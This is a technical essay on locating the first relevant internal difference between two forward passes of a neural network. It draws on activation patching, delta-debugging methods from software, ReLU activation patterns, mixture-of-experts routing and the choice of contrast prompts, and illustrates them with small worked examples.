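# Finding which internal computation of a neural network changes first when its inputs shift

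## What it means for an internal computation to change first

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long chain of arithmetic steps. Each step produces intermediate numbers, and nearly all of them change when the input changes. Most of these changes are small and do not affect the output, but a few carry the difference in the input that altered the network's behaviour. Someone who wants to know why a language model answered one question correctly and a near-copy of it wrongly will usually want to find where the two computations first differed in a way that affected the answer. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model computes its behaviour, by way of its internal values and parameters.

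The question is underspecified because "changes" and "first" each have several meanings, and the part of the network that changes first can depend on which meanings are used.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one complete computation from input to output, and activations are the numbers computed along the way. A component is any internal part whose activation a researcher can read or replace, from a single number up to a whole layer. The weights are fixed after training, so two forward passes on different inputs differ only in their activations.

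Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. From there on every token position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that read the stream and add something to it. The attention part consists of several heads, and a head moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mixture of what it reads at various positions and adds the result at the current one. The other part, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ for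 the embeddings, Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

with a rescaling step left out for simplicity. Because each part adds and never overwrites, the stream at any depth equals the embeddings plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have written so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey of the field, builds on the same update rule.

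The sum is convenient for anyone comparing two inputs. Subtract it for one input from the same sum for the other, and the difference in the stream splits exactly into pieces:

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta \text{Attn}_k + \Delta \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

One piece of the difference comes from the embeddings, and the rest comes from differences in what each component wrote. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads within an attention layer work in parallel and that their outputs add, so it makes sense to divide the attention pieces further and ask about one head rather than a whole layer. They also point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A difference can therefore enter early and only matter when a component many layers later uses it.

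### Why the bare question has a trivial answer

The base run is the forward pass on the original input, and the shifted run is the forward pass on the changed input. The first internal value to differ between them is always the encoding of the input. In a transformer, a token's embedding depends only on the token and its position, so replacing one word of a sentence with another that has the same number of tokens changes $h_0$ only at the replaced tokens. Attention then carries the difference to other positions.

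In most language models, attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. Changing a token therefore changes nothing at earlier positions, at any depth. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof. Positions before the first altered token have identical embeddings in both runs, and if they are identical after one layer, they are identical after the next, because everything they draw on is identical. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) applies this result, which lets a system store the attention data for an opening passage once and reuse it exactly under any continuation. Finding where in the text the change begins is therefore trivial, because it begins at the first altered token.

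Requiring that the change affect the output is not enough to make the question informative. Copying all the embeddings from the shifted run into the base run makes the rest of the computation identical to the shifted run, including the output. Copying the full residual stream at any layer does the same, provided the copy covers all positions. The question becomes informative only when the candidates are smaller than the network's whole state at a given depth and there is a standard for which changes count.

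### What counts as a change

In a network with four internal units, the standards can give different answers about which computation changes first. The network uses the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is "on" when its value is above zero. The input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. The first layer computes $p = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $q = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the second computes $t = \text{ReLU}(p)$ and $r = \text{ReLU}(q - 1.5)$, and the output is $y = 4r + 0t$. The base input (1, 1) gives an output of 0, and the shifted input (3, 2) gives an output of 2.

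| Unit | Layer | Base run | Shifted run | Output if this one value is copied into the base run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| t | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| r | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

All four units change numerically. The largest change in the first layer is in p, but it doesn't affect the output because p feeds only t, which the output multiplies by zero. The change in q is half as big and accounts for the entire effect on the output. The only unit that switches on is r, a layer later. Ranking first-layer units by the size of their change would therefore pick p, and looking for the unit that flips from off to on would pick r. Both methods would miss q, which has the earliest change that affects the output.

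Numerical change is the weakest standard, and it is too weak to be of much use in real networks because rounding can change activations even when the input stays the same. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran identical texts through three language models and varied the batch size, which is the number of texts the hardware processes together. Batch size affects the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, varying the batch size changed the activations at the end of the prompt by a median of about 1.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 percent in Qwen3-8B and 0.5 percent in Gemma-3-4B. With 32-bit numbers, almost all of the Llama and Qwen activations at that point were bit-for-bit identical.

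Changes this small can still affect what the model writes. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that read some property of the text off the activations. When batch size or number format changed, only 0.076 percent of the probes' classifications at the end of the prompt changed. The model's generated tokens changed more often. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of the texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for a quarter of the texts. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can be enough to change which one the model picks. The size of an internal change, whether large or small, therefore can't be used to judge its relevance.

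A stricter standard requires a change to exceed ordinary variation. This variation is described by a null band, the range of differences found between inputs that do not differ in the property under study. The first detectable difference is the earliest one that exceeds its component's null band. In the small network, suppose that everyday inputs have $x_1$ anywhere between 0 and 4 but $x_2$ only between 0.8 and 1.2. Then the change in p from 1 to 3 is within ordinary variation, while the smaller change in q from 1 to 2 exceeds it. If the two ranges are swapped, the change in p is detectable although p is irrelevant, and the change in q is not detectable although the output depends on q. Detectability therefore measures how unusual a value is, not whether any later computation depends on it.

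Finding the first relevant difference takes an intervention. It is the difference in the earliest component that changes the output when that difference alone is copied into the base run. The last column of the table shows the results of this test, done by hand, and among the internal units the first relevant difference is in q. In large networks this procedure is called activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as substituting some of the activity at an intermediate layer from one forward pass into another.

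Whether a unit is relevant in this sense still depends on how far the input shifts. If the new input had raised $x_2$ only to 1.4, r would have stayed at zero, and the change in q would have had no effect. A search that copies one unit at a time can also miss effects that require two units. Suppose a different network had the output $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 4)$. The same two inputs give outputs of 0 and 1, but the output stays at 0 unless both p and q are copied.

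It is also unclear whether q is the interesting answer, because q only passes $x_2$ along, while r computes something new, namely how far $x_2$ exceeds 1.5. The unit q is right for someone who wants the earliest internal place to monitor or intervene, but r, even though it comes second, is more informative for someone who wants to know what about the input made the difference. No definition settles which goal should matter, and it seems better to decide before the search than after.

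### What counts as first

"First" most commonly refers to depth, so a component in layer 3 comes before one in layer 5. But many components have the same depth, such as p and q in the small network or the heads in one transformer layer, so depth doesn't order them.

Components are ordered by position in the text as well as by depth. With the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the two runs are identical at "The capital of", differ at the country's name from the embeddings onward, and differ at "is" only after some attention head has moved information there from the country's name. A component in layer 10 at the country's name comes before a component in layer 3 at "is" by position, but after it by depth. Neither can influence the other, because information never flows to an earlier layer or an earlier position, so which one changes first depends on the ordering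 chosen. Clock time doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on how the transformer is run. When it processes a prompt, the hardware typically computes each layer for many positions at once, but when it generates text, it completes all layers for one token before starting on the next.

Generated text adds a complication because each new token becomes part of the input for later tokens. Once two runs produce different tokens, their inputs differ, so their later computations differ for a reason that has little to do with the original change. In Khatri's experiment, between 0.12 and 0.15 percent of the probes' verdicts changed where the generated tokens still matched, compared with 12.9 percent where they had diverged. The experiment logged only the end of the prompt and the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens, so the first disagreement it logged may have come later than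 the true first one.

In the remaining sense, "first" refers to the date of the change. The operators of a deployed network, which receives a stream of inputs, may want to know when a component's activations started to leave their usual range. In the small network, $x_2$ is normally between 0.8 and 1.2. If it starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 a day, the value of q changes after one day and leaves its usual range after three, when it reaches 1.3. The output does not change until the sixth day, when q reaches 1.6 and r switches on. The relevant date depends on whether the operators want to detect any change in q, an unusual value of q, or a change in the output.

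### The same problem in software debugging

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before anyone searched inside transformers. When a program works on one input and fails on another, the programmer has to find which difference between the two runs caused the failure. This is hard because the program passes through thousands of states before it fails, where a state is all the variables and their values at one moment, and the states of the two runs differ in many places.

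Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, looked for the causes of program failures with an experiment that a computer can run unaided. His main case was a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, that crashed on one small source file but worked when the characters "+ 1.0" were removed. His tool paused both runs at the same place, listed the variables that differed, copied some of the failing run's values into the passing run, and let it continue. If the program then crashed in the original way, the copied values contained a cause. If it finished normally, they did not. If it did something else, the test was unresolved, and the tool tried a smaller set of values. Repeating this procedure, which Zeller calls delta debugging, narrows the difference much as a binary search would.

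At the start of the compiler's run, the states held about 27,000 values, and only the name of the input file differed. This is the trivial answer again. Midway through, 871 values differed. Copying either half of them at once made the compiler abort and report an inconsistent state, but 44 tests still narrowed the 871 to one, a node representing the plus sign in the compiler's internal tree. Shortly before the crash, 1,224 values differed, and 15 tests narrowed them to a single pointer, which created a loop in the tree and made the compiler recurse endlessly.

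The result is a chain of causes that runs from the file name to the plus node to the loop. Zeller notes that causality does not single out any of these links, since changing any one of them prevents the crash. In his view, calling one of them the error requires a judgment about what the program was supposed to do.

*Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) added a search over time for cause transitions, the moments when one variable stops being the cause of the failure and another becomes the cause. Its example is a short program that should sort the numbers it receives. The program correctly prints 7 8 9 when given 9, 8 and 7, but prints 0 11 when given 11 and 14.

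The program uses the wrong count when it sorts. It uses `argc`, which counts the words on the command line including the program's own name, so for two numbers it equals 3. The program reserves room for two numbers in an array `a` but sorts three, so it includes `a[2]`, a memory cell past the end of the array. In the failing run, that cell contains 0, which moves to the front and pushes out the 14. The passing run has the same error, but the cell contains 1961, which is larger than the real numbers, so it stays at the end and the program never prints it.

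At the first statement, delta debugging identifies `argc` as the cause: changing it alone decides whether the failure occurs. Just before printing, the cause is `a[0]`, which holds the zero. Somewhere in between, the cause has moved. Cleve and Zeller's algorithm tests a point between the two, at the call to the sorting routine, and finds `a[2]`. At that point, setting `a[2]` to 0 in the passing run yields 0 8 9, and setting it to 7 in the failing run yields 7 11. The algorithm keeps dividing the intervals until it has three transitions:

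- from `argc` to `a[2]`, between the loop that fills the array and the call to the sorting routine;
- from `a[2]` to a temporary variable `v`, where the routine picks up the number it is about to place;
- from `v` to `a[0]`, where the routine puts that number down at the front.

After the first of these, `argc` still differs between the two runs, but it no longer matters because something else now carries its influence. Similarly, altering unit q in the small network has no effect on the output once the second layer has computed r. I am less confident that one cause would fully replace another in a transformer, where the residual stream retains what earlier components wrote and any later layer can still read it. An old cause may therefore keep affecting the output alongside the new one.

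The example also shows that comparing two runs reveals a mistake only indirectly when both runs contain it. Nothing is wrong with the value of `a[2]`, since the program should never have used that cell. The real mistake is a count that is one too high in both runs, so it shows up only through the variables it causes the program to use. The method still did very well on the GCC crash, where the last transition was one dependency step from the defect, leaving a programmer two lines to examine out of 338,000. Results were more modest on a standard collection of 129 faulty variants of small programs. Cleve and Zeller pinpointed the defect in 4.65 percent of the runs. In 26.36 percent, a programmer could ignore at least 90 percent of the code, compared with 16.51 percent for the best earlier method.

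Copying part of one run's state into another can give a misleading explanation of why the runs differ, a problem that *Comparative Causality* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) examines. Consider a program that reads y and z, sets y to 5 if y is above 1 and z is below 6, otherwise adds 1 to y, and then prints y. With y = 1 and z = 3 it prints 2. With y = 2 and z = 6 it prints 3. The difference in y explains the difference in output, because both runs take the "otherwise" path. But if only y = 2 is copied into the first run, both conditions hold and the program prints 5, which neither original run did. Delta debugging would therefore conclude that z must be part of the cause. This kind of confounding distorted delta debugging's explanations for 11 of 15 real bugs.

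To fix this, they copied values in both directions between the runs and kept the mixed run on paths that at least one of the original runs had taken. This method captured the root cause of 11 of the 15 bugs, while the older method captured 4.

Researchers have since applied the approach to transformers. *AtPatch* (2026) cites delta debugging as the inspiration for its search, which treats attention patterns, the weights with which heads mix positions, as program states to compare between a clean and a compromised input. It is uncertain how well the analogy holds. Zeller expected his method to have difficulty with programs in which a large part of the state determines the outcome, and he named numerical programs as a typical case. A neural network is a numerical program, so 871 differences inside one may not reduce to a single cause.

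Mixed states are a hazard here too, and one occurs in the four-unit network. Copying only t = 3 into the base run leaves p = 1, a combination that no input could produce because t always equals p when the network runs undisturbed. The mismatch does no harm in this network because no unit reads both p and t. In a transformer, later layers read a stream to which all the earlier components have contributed, so such a mismatch can affect the output by itself.

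## Why a neural network has no branch point to find

Zeller's tool compared two runs of a program at matching moments. Finding these moments takes work because a program may skip a statement in one run or repeat a loop more often in the other. But skipped statements also help the programmer, because the first `if` that takes a different branch in the two runs is a definite point where they diverge. A neural network usually performs the same sequence of operations on every input, so each moment in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other, but there is no branch at which the runs diverge.

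### How programmers find where two runs part

*Differential Slicing* (Johnson, Caballero and colleagues, 2011) automated this search for security analysts, who often have one run of a program that crashes and a similar run that doesn't. The tool compares traces, which record every instruction the processor carried out and the values it used. It steps through both traces together while the instructions match. When a branch sends the runs different ways, the tool marks a divergence point and moves ahead in each trace to where the two paths rejoin, such as the end of an `if` block. The same instruction can occur many times in loops and repeated function calls, so the tool keeps a stack of the branches and calls each run is inside, and matches two instructions only when the stacks agree.

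Once the traces are aligned, two kinds of difference remain. A flow difference is a statement that runs in only one trace. A value difference is a variable that has different values in a statement that both traces run. Johnson and colleagues illustrate them with a short C program that copies its two arguments and compares them. The program reserves memory for the first argument only if its length isn't zero. Given "bar" and "bazaar", it works. Given an empty string and "foo", it skips the reservation and crashes when it tries to copy the string into unreserved memory. The runs diverge at `if (len1)`, which makes the skipped reservation a flow difference.

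Even here, the two runs differ before the branch. The first argument differs from the start, and so does its length, which the program computes before it reaches the `if`. The branch is where a difference in values changes which statements run. The second argument also differs but plays no part in the crash, so the tool excludes it by working backwards from the crash. It traces a value difference to the instruction that set the value, and a flow difference to the divergence point that caused it. This requires both traces, because the statement that matters never ran in the crashing one. Five of the 11 real vulnerabilities in the evaluation were of this type.

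For each vulnerability, Johnson and colleagues used two inputs that differed by a single changed or missing byte. In ten of the eleven cases, the tool traced the crash to one input difference. In the other, it also listed six spurious differences. One crash in Adobe Reader had traces of 408,618 and 272,994 instructions, which the tool reduced to 36 and 34. The full traces diverged and rejoined often, leaving 39 stretches in one trace or the other without a counterpart, and only four of these were relevant to the crash. Across the eight largest cases, the relevant share ranged from about 5 to 60 percent. So even in an ordinary program, the first branch that differs may well be irrelevant.

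The tool also located the triggers in two malware samples. Conficker does no harm on a machine with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and the tool found the instruction that compares the layout's code with the Ukrainian one. Netsky makes the computer beep between 6 and 9 in the morning on one date. By comparing runs at 7:24 am and 12:24 pm, the tool found a check for whether the hour is 7. It did not report the check for 6, which fails in both runs, because comparing two runs reveals only the branches where they diverge.

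Much of this success depends on values being exactly equal in both runs. When a value used by an instruction matches, the tool stops tracing that value back. Memory addresses can differ between runs even when they point to equivalent things, so Johnson and colleagues added rules for treating such addresses as equal. In one case, the rules cut the graph for the passing run from 4,854 instructions to 81.

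### The same steps for every input

A dense network, meaning one that uses all its weights on every input, has neither branches nor many equal values. Mayer (2022), in *Trying to find the underlying structure of computational systems*, explains how programs differ from neural networks using a function that returns $b + c$ if $a$ is true and $b - c$ if it is false. In a program, the value of $a$ determines which operation runs, whereas a neural network's graph of operations is the same for every input. A commenter suggested writing the function as $a(b+c) + (1-a)(b-c)$, with $a$ equal to 1 or 0, and Mayer objected that this version computes both results, which the program doesn't do. That is true, but a dense network would do something close to the commenter's version, computing both results and multiplying one of them by zero.

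Aligning two runs is therefore trivial if both inputs have the same number of tokens. Unit 12 of layer 5 at the third token in one run corresponds to the same unit at the same token in the other. Both runs perform the same operations, so they can differ only in their values. Almost every value after the first changed token differs at least slightly, so a backward search could discard little.

A network can work without branches even on a task that seems to need them. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, built a network by hand that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly with 107 layers. It follows bitonic sort, which fixes in advance which positions in the list to compare at each step, so runs on different lists differ only in the numbers compared. Quicksort chooses its next comparisons based on the results of earlier ones, so two runs on different lists can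 diverge at a specific comparison.

A dense language model makes one discrete choice, when it picks the next token. But that choice comes after the last layer, so it cannot show where inside the network the difference arose.

### ReLU units as if-statements

The ReLU unit is the closest thing to an `if` in many networks, and Huybrechs treats its on and off states as the two branches of an if-statement. Several units can combine to express larger if-then-else statements, for example $\max(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(x - y) + y$. But the output must be a continuous function of the input, so the two branches have to agree at the switching point.

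The C program has no such restriction, so one extra character in an argument can make it crash. In the small four-unit network, r switches on when $x_2$ passes 1.5. This abruptly changes the rule that relates the output to the input, but at $x_2 = 1.51$ the output has risen only from 0 to 0.04.

These rules have an exact description. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, use the activation pattern, a list with a 1 for every hidden unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For each layer $l$, let $D_l$ be a matrix with that layer's part of the pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $D_l$ keeps the values of the units that are on and deletes the others, which is what ReLU does. With weight matrices $W_0$ to $W_L$, the output is then

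$$y = W_L D_L W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_0\, x + \text{a constant}$$

where the constant also depends only on the pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, so do all the matrices, and the network is a linear function. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of linear pieces, one per region. For positive inputs, the small network has two:

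$$y = 0 \ \text{ if } x_2 \le 1.5, \qquad y = 4x_2 - 6 \ \text{ if } x_2 > 1.5$$

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that converts a network of piecewise-linear units into an exactly equivalent decision tree, which does contain branch points. Each node of the tree tests a weighted combination of the inputs to determine whether a particular unit is on, and each leaf holds one linear piece. Two inputs follow the same path down the tree until a node separates them, just as two runs of a program stay together until a branch.

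In the small network, that is the node for r. The base and shifted inputs have the patterns 1110 and 1111, in the order p, q, t, r. The tree would miss the first relevant difference because q is on in both runs.

Other inputs show that a switch is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change in the output. Moving $x_1$ from 1 to −1 while $x_2$ stays at 1 switches off both p and t, but the output remains 0. Moving $x_2$ from 1.6 to 2 switches nothing, but the output rises from 0.4 to 2.

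The problem is worse in larger networks. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has a pattern 10,000 entries long, and a transformer has such a pattern at every token position. If only 1 percent of the entries differed between two inputs, each position would still have 100 candidates for the branch point. Depth would not fully order them, because units in the same layer don't depend on one another. A tree can test those units in any order, so whoever builds the tree chooses which of them separates the two inputs first.

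The number of regions also grows quickly. Sudjianto and colleagues drew a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units that already has 22. Dhayalkar (2025), in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, treats regions as points in a graph and links two of them when they share a side, where one unit switches on or off. In theory the links connect all the regions. Dhayalkar tested this on small two-input networks by sampling 100,000 inputs. With four layers of 128 units, the sampled graph had several disconnected parts, probably because the sample had missed some regions. Monke and colleagues also expect their conversion to have trouble scaling to more complex networks and data such as images.

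Dhayalkar's map suggests another sense of "first". An input that moves gradually from its base value to its shifted value usually crosses the boundaries between regions one at a time. In the small network, it crosses one boundary, halfway through the shift. This orders the switches by how large a shift each needs, which helps in judging how close an input is to a change of rule, but the network does not compute anything in this order.

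### Units that switch gradually

ReLU has a definite switching point, but many units in language models don't. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, notes that the MLPs of modern language models typically use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum of their inputs by a smooth function of another. Monke and colleagues can only approximate smooth units with linear pieces, and a good approximation may need so many pieces that the tree becomes impractical.

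The sigmoid shows what happens to a branch when its switch is smooth. It rises from 0 to 1 according to

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kx}}$$

where $k$ sets the steepness. It reaches 0.1 where $e^{-kx} = 9$, at $x = -\ln 9 / k$, and 0.9 at $x = +\ln 9 / k$. The switch from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes a distance of $2 \ln 9 / k$, or about $4.4/k$. With $k = 1$ the distance is 4.4, and with $k = 50$ it is 0.088.

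Suppose an input shift moves $x$ from −0.5 to 0.5. At $k = 50$, the unit goes from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1, so we can reasonably call this a branch. At $k = 1$, it goes from 0.38 to 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would count this as switching on, but not a rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which is a larger change. Whether a smooth unit acts as a branch depends on how its steepness compares with the size of the shift, so the same unit can act as a branch for one pair of inputs and not for another.

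Attention behaves similarly. When a head divides its attention between two positions, the share that goes to one is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, with $k = 1$. That share rises gradually from 10 to 90 percent as the difference increases by 4.4.

### Expert routing is a real branch

Some transformers do contain a discrete choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP gives way to several smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, set out the usual procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a weight matrix, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

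$$\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} \alpha_i\, f_i(h)$$

Experts that aren't chosen don't run. If the chosen experts differ between two runs, one run carries out operations that the other doesn't, which is a flow difference as Johnson and colleagues define it.

The output can also jump. Suppose $K = 2$ and experts 2, 7 and 8 have the highest scores, 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00. The router chooses experts 2 and 7 with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If expert 8's score rises by 0.02, expert 8 replaces expert 7, and the output changes by about $0.12\,(f_8(h) - f_7(h))$. This change does not shrink to zero as the input shift gets smaller, whereas the change at a ReLU's switching point does.

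For a single token, the usual measure of such changes is the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts chosen in both runs divided by the number chosen in either. Replacing one of two experts, as in going from {2, 7} to {2, 8}, gives 1/3, while replacing one of eight gives 7/9, so scores from models with different $K$ aren't directly comparable.

For whole populations of inputs, researchers compare how often the tokens of each population go to each expert. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of shares and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

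$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 for identical shares and $\ln 2$ when the populations have no expert in common. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports its square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance and makes several pairs of populations easier to compare.

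The share of tokens sent to each expert can hide changes in individual tokens. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves the opposite way, the divergence is 0 although both tokens have changed experts. Training may encourage this. For example, *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts equally, which can keep the shares level while individual tokens switch experts.

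### Where routing changes, and whether it matters

Li measured how easily routing changes at each depth in a Granite model with 3 billion parameters. He added random noise to the input of each mixture-of-experts layer and compared the chosen experts with and without it. The choices changed most in layers 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and above all 28–31, the last four. The noise seems too large to call minimal, as Li does. In this comparison, its standard deviation in each coordinate was 1 percent of the length of the whole vector, which makes the noise about 40 percent as long as the vector itself when there are 1,600 coordinates. Li cautions that the pattern of layers is specific to this model.

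In a second experiment, Li replaced the router's choice with a random draw that favoured high-scoring experts, one layer at a time. Doing this in either of the first two layers clearly reduced the model's accuracy, but in most of the middle and later layers accuracy barely changed. Routing that flips easily therefore doesn't always affect the answer, and a search for the first flipped expert could stop at a flip that has no effect.

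Chen and colleagues studied a shift between populations by running Qwen3-30B-A3B on parallel texts in different languages. Routing was most similar across languages in the middle layers and less similar in the early and late ones. Because the routing already differs at the start, no later layer is a branch point, and looking for the first layer with different routing gives the trivial answer again.

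They also tested whether these differences matter by blocking the experts that the model uses almost exclusively for one language. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on grade-school math problems when the experts for the problem's language were blocked.

| Layers with blocked experts | Swahili | Bengali | German | English | Average of 8 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 84.5 |
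| Early | 6.8 | 53.6 | 85.6 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Middle | 48.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 83.6 |
| Late | 20.4 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 94.4 | 78.4 |

Early routing mattered a lot for Swahili and Bengali but hardly at all for German and English. The contrast between depths is harder to interpret because the early and late layers contain more language-exclusive experts than the middle ones, so blocking those experts probably removed more of the network there.

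Changes much smaller than a change of language can alter which experts are chosen. Reinforcement learning systems often run the same text through two programs, one that generates it and one that trains on it, and these programs round numbers differently. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes such a system, notes that the rounding differences can change the chosen experts independently at every layer and for every token. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the problem grows with the number of experts. Early in training, it found near-ties in 2.7 percent of routing decisions with 8 experts and in 23.3 percent with 64.

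Many of these flips may be harmless. *MoE Pretraining* also compared models trained with different arrangements of the hardware. With 32 or 64 experts, nearly all routing decisions differed, yet the models' predictions diverged no more than they did with 8 experts. The paper attributes this to many small experts being interchangeable. Because the models had different weights, this is only indirect evidence about how one model responds to shifted inputs. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the weights and text fixed and added noise only to the routing. The more noise it added, the further the next-token predictions moved from the original ones. Enough flips together therefore do change the output, even if a single flip often doesn't.

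The router also doesn't account for all of the difference between two runs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes recording the experts chosen during generation and forcing the training program to use the same ones. When *Relax* (2026) applied this to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities fell by only about 38 percent, even though every token now went to the same experts in both. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different kinds of text rely on different neurons within the same expert. A search limited to routing would miss these differences, just as comparing activation patterns misses the change in q.

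### Drawing a line without a branch

Without a branch point, the investigator has to decide where the runs diverge. One way is to set a threshold and take the first component whose difference exceeds it. Another is to plot the difference layer by layer and look for a change point, the depth at which the curve moves to a new level, which is called the onset layer.

Different rules for choosing the layer can easily select different layers. Suppose the difference between two runs, as a fraction of the activation's usual size, is 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50 in layers 1 to 6. A threshold of 0.04 selects layer 3, a threshold of 0.1 selects layer 4, and a rule that looks for the largest single step selects layer 5. Nothing in the network favours one rule over the others. Two investigators will agree on layer 3 only if they also agree on the threshold of 0.04, whereas programmers comparing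 two execution traces can agree on which `if` went differently without choosing a threshold. Anyone who reports layer 3 therefore has to justify using 0.04, for example because it is the upper end of the null band, and the justification is more convincing if it was settled before anyone saw the differences.

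## Choosing the inputs and the internal units to compare

A threshold can only sort the differences that the inputs produce. If both inputs are English sentences about landmarks, the components that recognise English will behave almost identically in both runs, so comparing the runs won't identify them, even if the answer depends heavily on them. The choice of inputs therefore determines which components a search can find, while the internal unit compared, such as a layer or a neuron, determines how precisely the search can describe them.

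### What a pair of inputs can expose

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark and recall its location. Comparing it with an Italian version of the same prompt locates components that track the language, but may miss those that recall the location. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only represents that the answer should be a country.

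In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) conclude that the second input largely defines the task. Much depends on a few names in the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". The table lists possible changes, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the changed prompt | Expected answer | What the comparison can locate |
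|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Components that track who receives the milk, or where that name stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Components that track who receives the milk, with the position held fixed |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Components that carry the identities of the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | Unclear | Components that respond to the repetition of a name |

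### A good pair and a bad pair

The first row of the table gives a good contrast pair:

- John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to
- John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to

If every word and full stop is one token, both prompts have 15 tokens and differ only at the ninth, so the two runs line up token by token. Because the correct answers also differ, a researcher can measure how far a copied activation moves the output from "Mary" towards "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same kind of substitution and stresses that both prompts remain ordinary sentences of the kind under study.

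This pair would locate components that detect which name occurs twice and components that use this to choose the answer. But the answer changes from Mary to John and also moves from the second name to the first, so a component that differs between the runs might represent "John" or "the first name". The table's second row separates these possibilities by changing the answer from Mary to John while keeping it in second place.

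Comparing the original sentence with "At the store yesterday, Mary bought some milk for" would be a bad way to study the change of giver. The opening, the verb and the number of names change too, and the new prompt has only ten tokens, so "Mary" is compared with "store" at the third position. The new prompt also has no single correct answer. The runs differ from the first token onward, and a component that differs between them could be responding to any of these changes.

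The two inputs should have different correct answers if the goal is to find the first relevant difference, but they can have the same answer if the goal is to find the first detectable one. In both searches, the inputs should have the same number of tokens, which depends on the model. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in every model they test. They leave Gemma and Qwen out of their circuit tests on arithmetic because these models split numbers into digits. When they look for the variables a model uses, they discard examples the model gets wrong, since a wrong answer may not come from the mechanism under study.

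Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that this can change the result. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped one subject for another. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, though they don't dismiss the noise results as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

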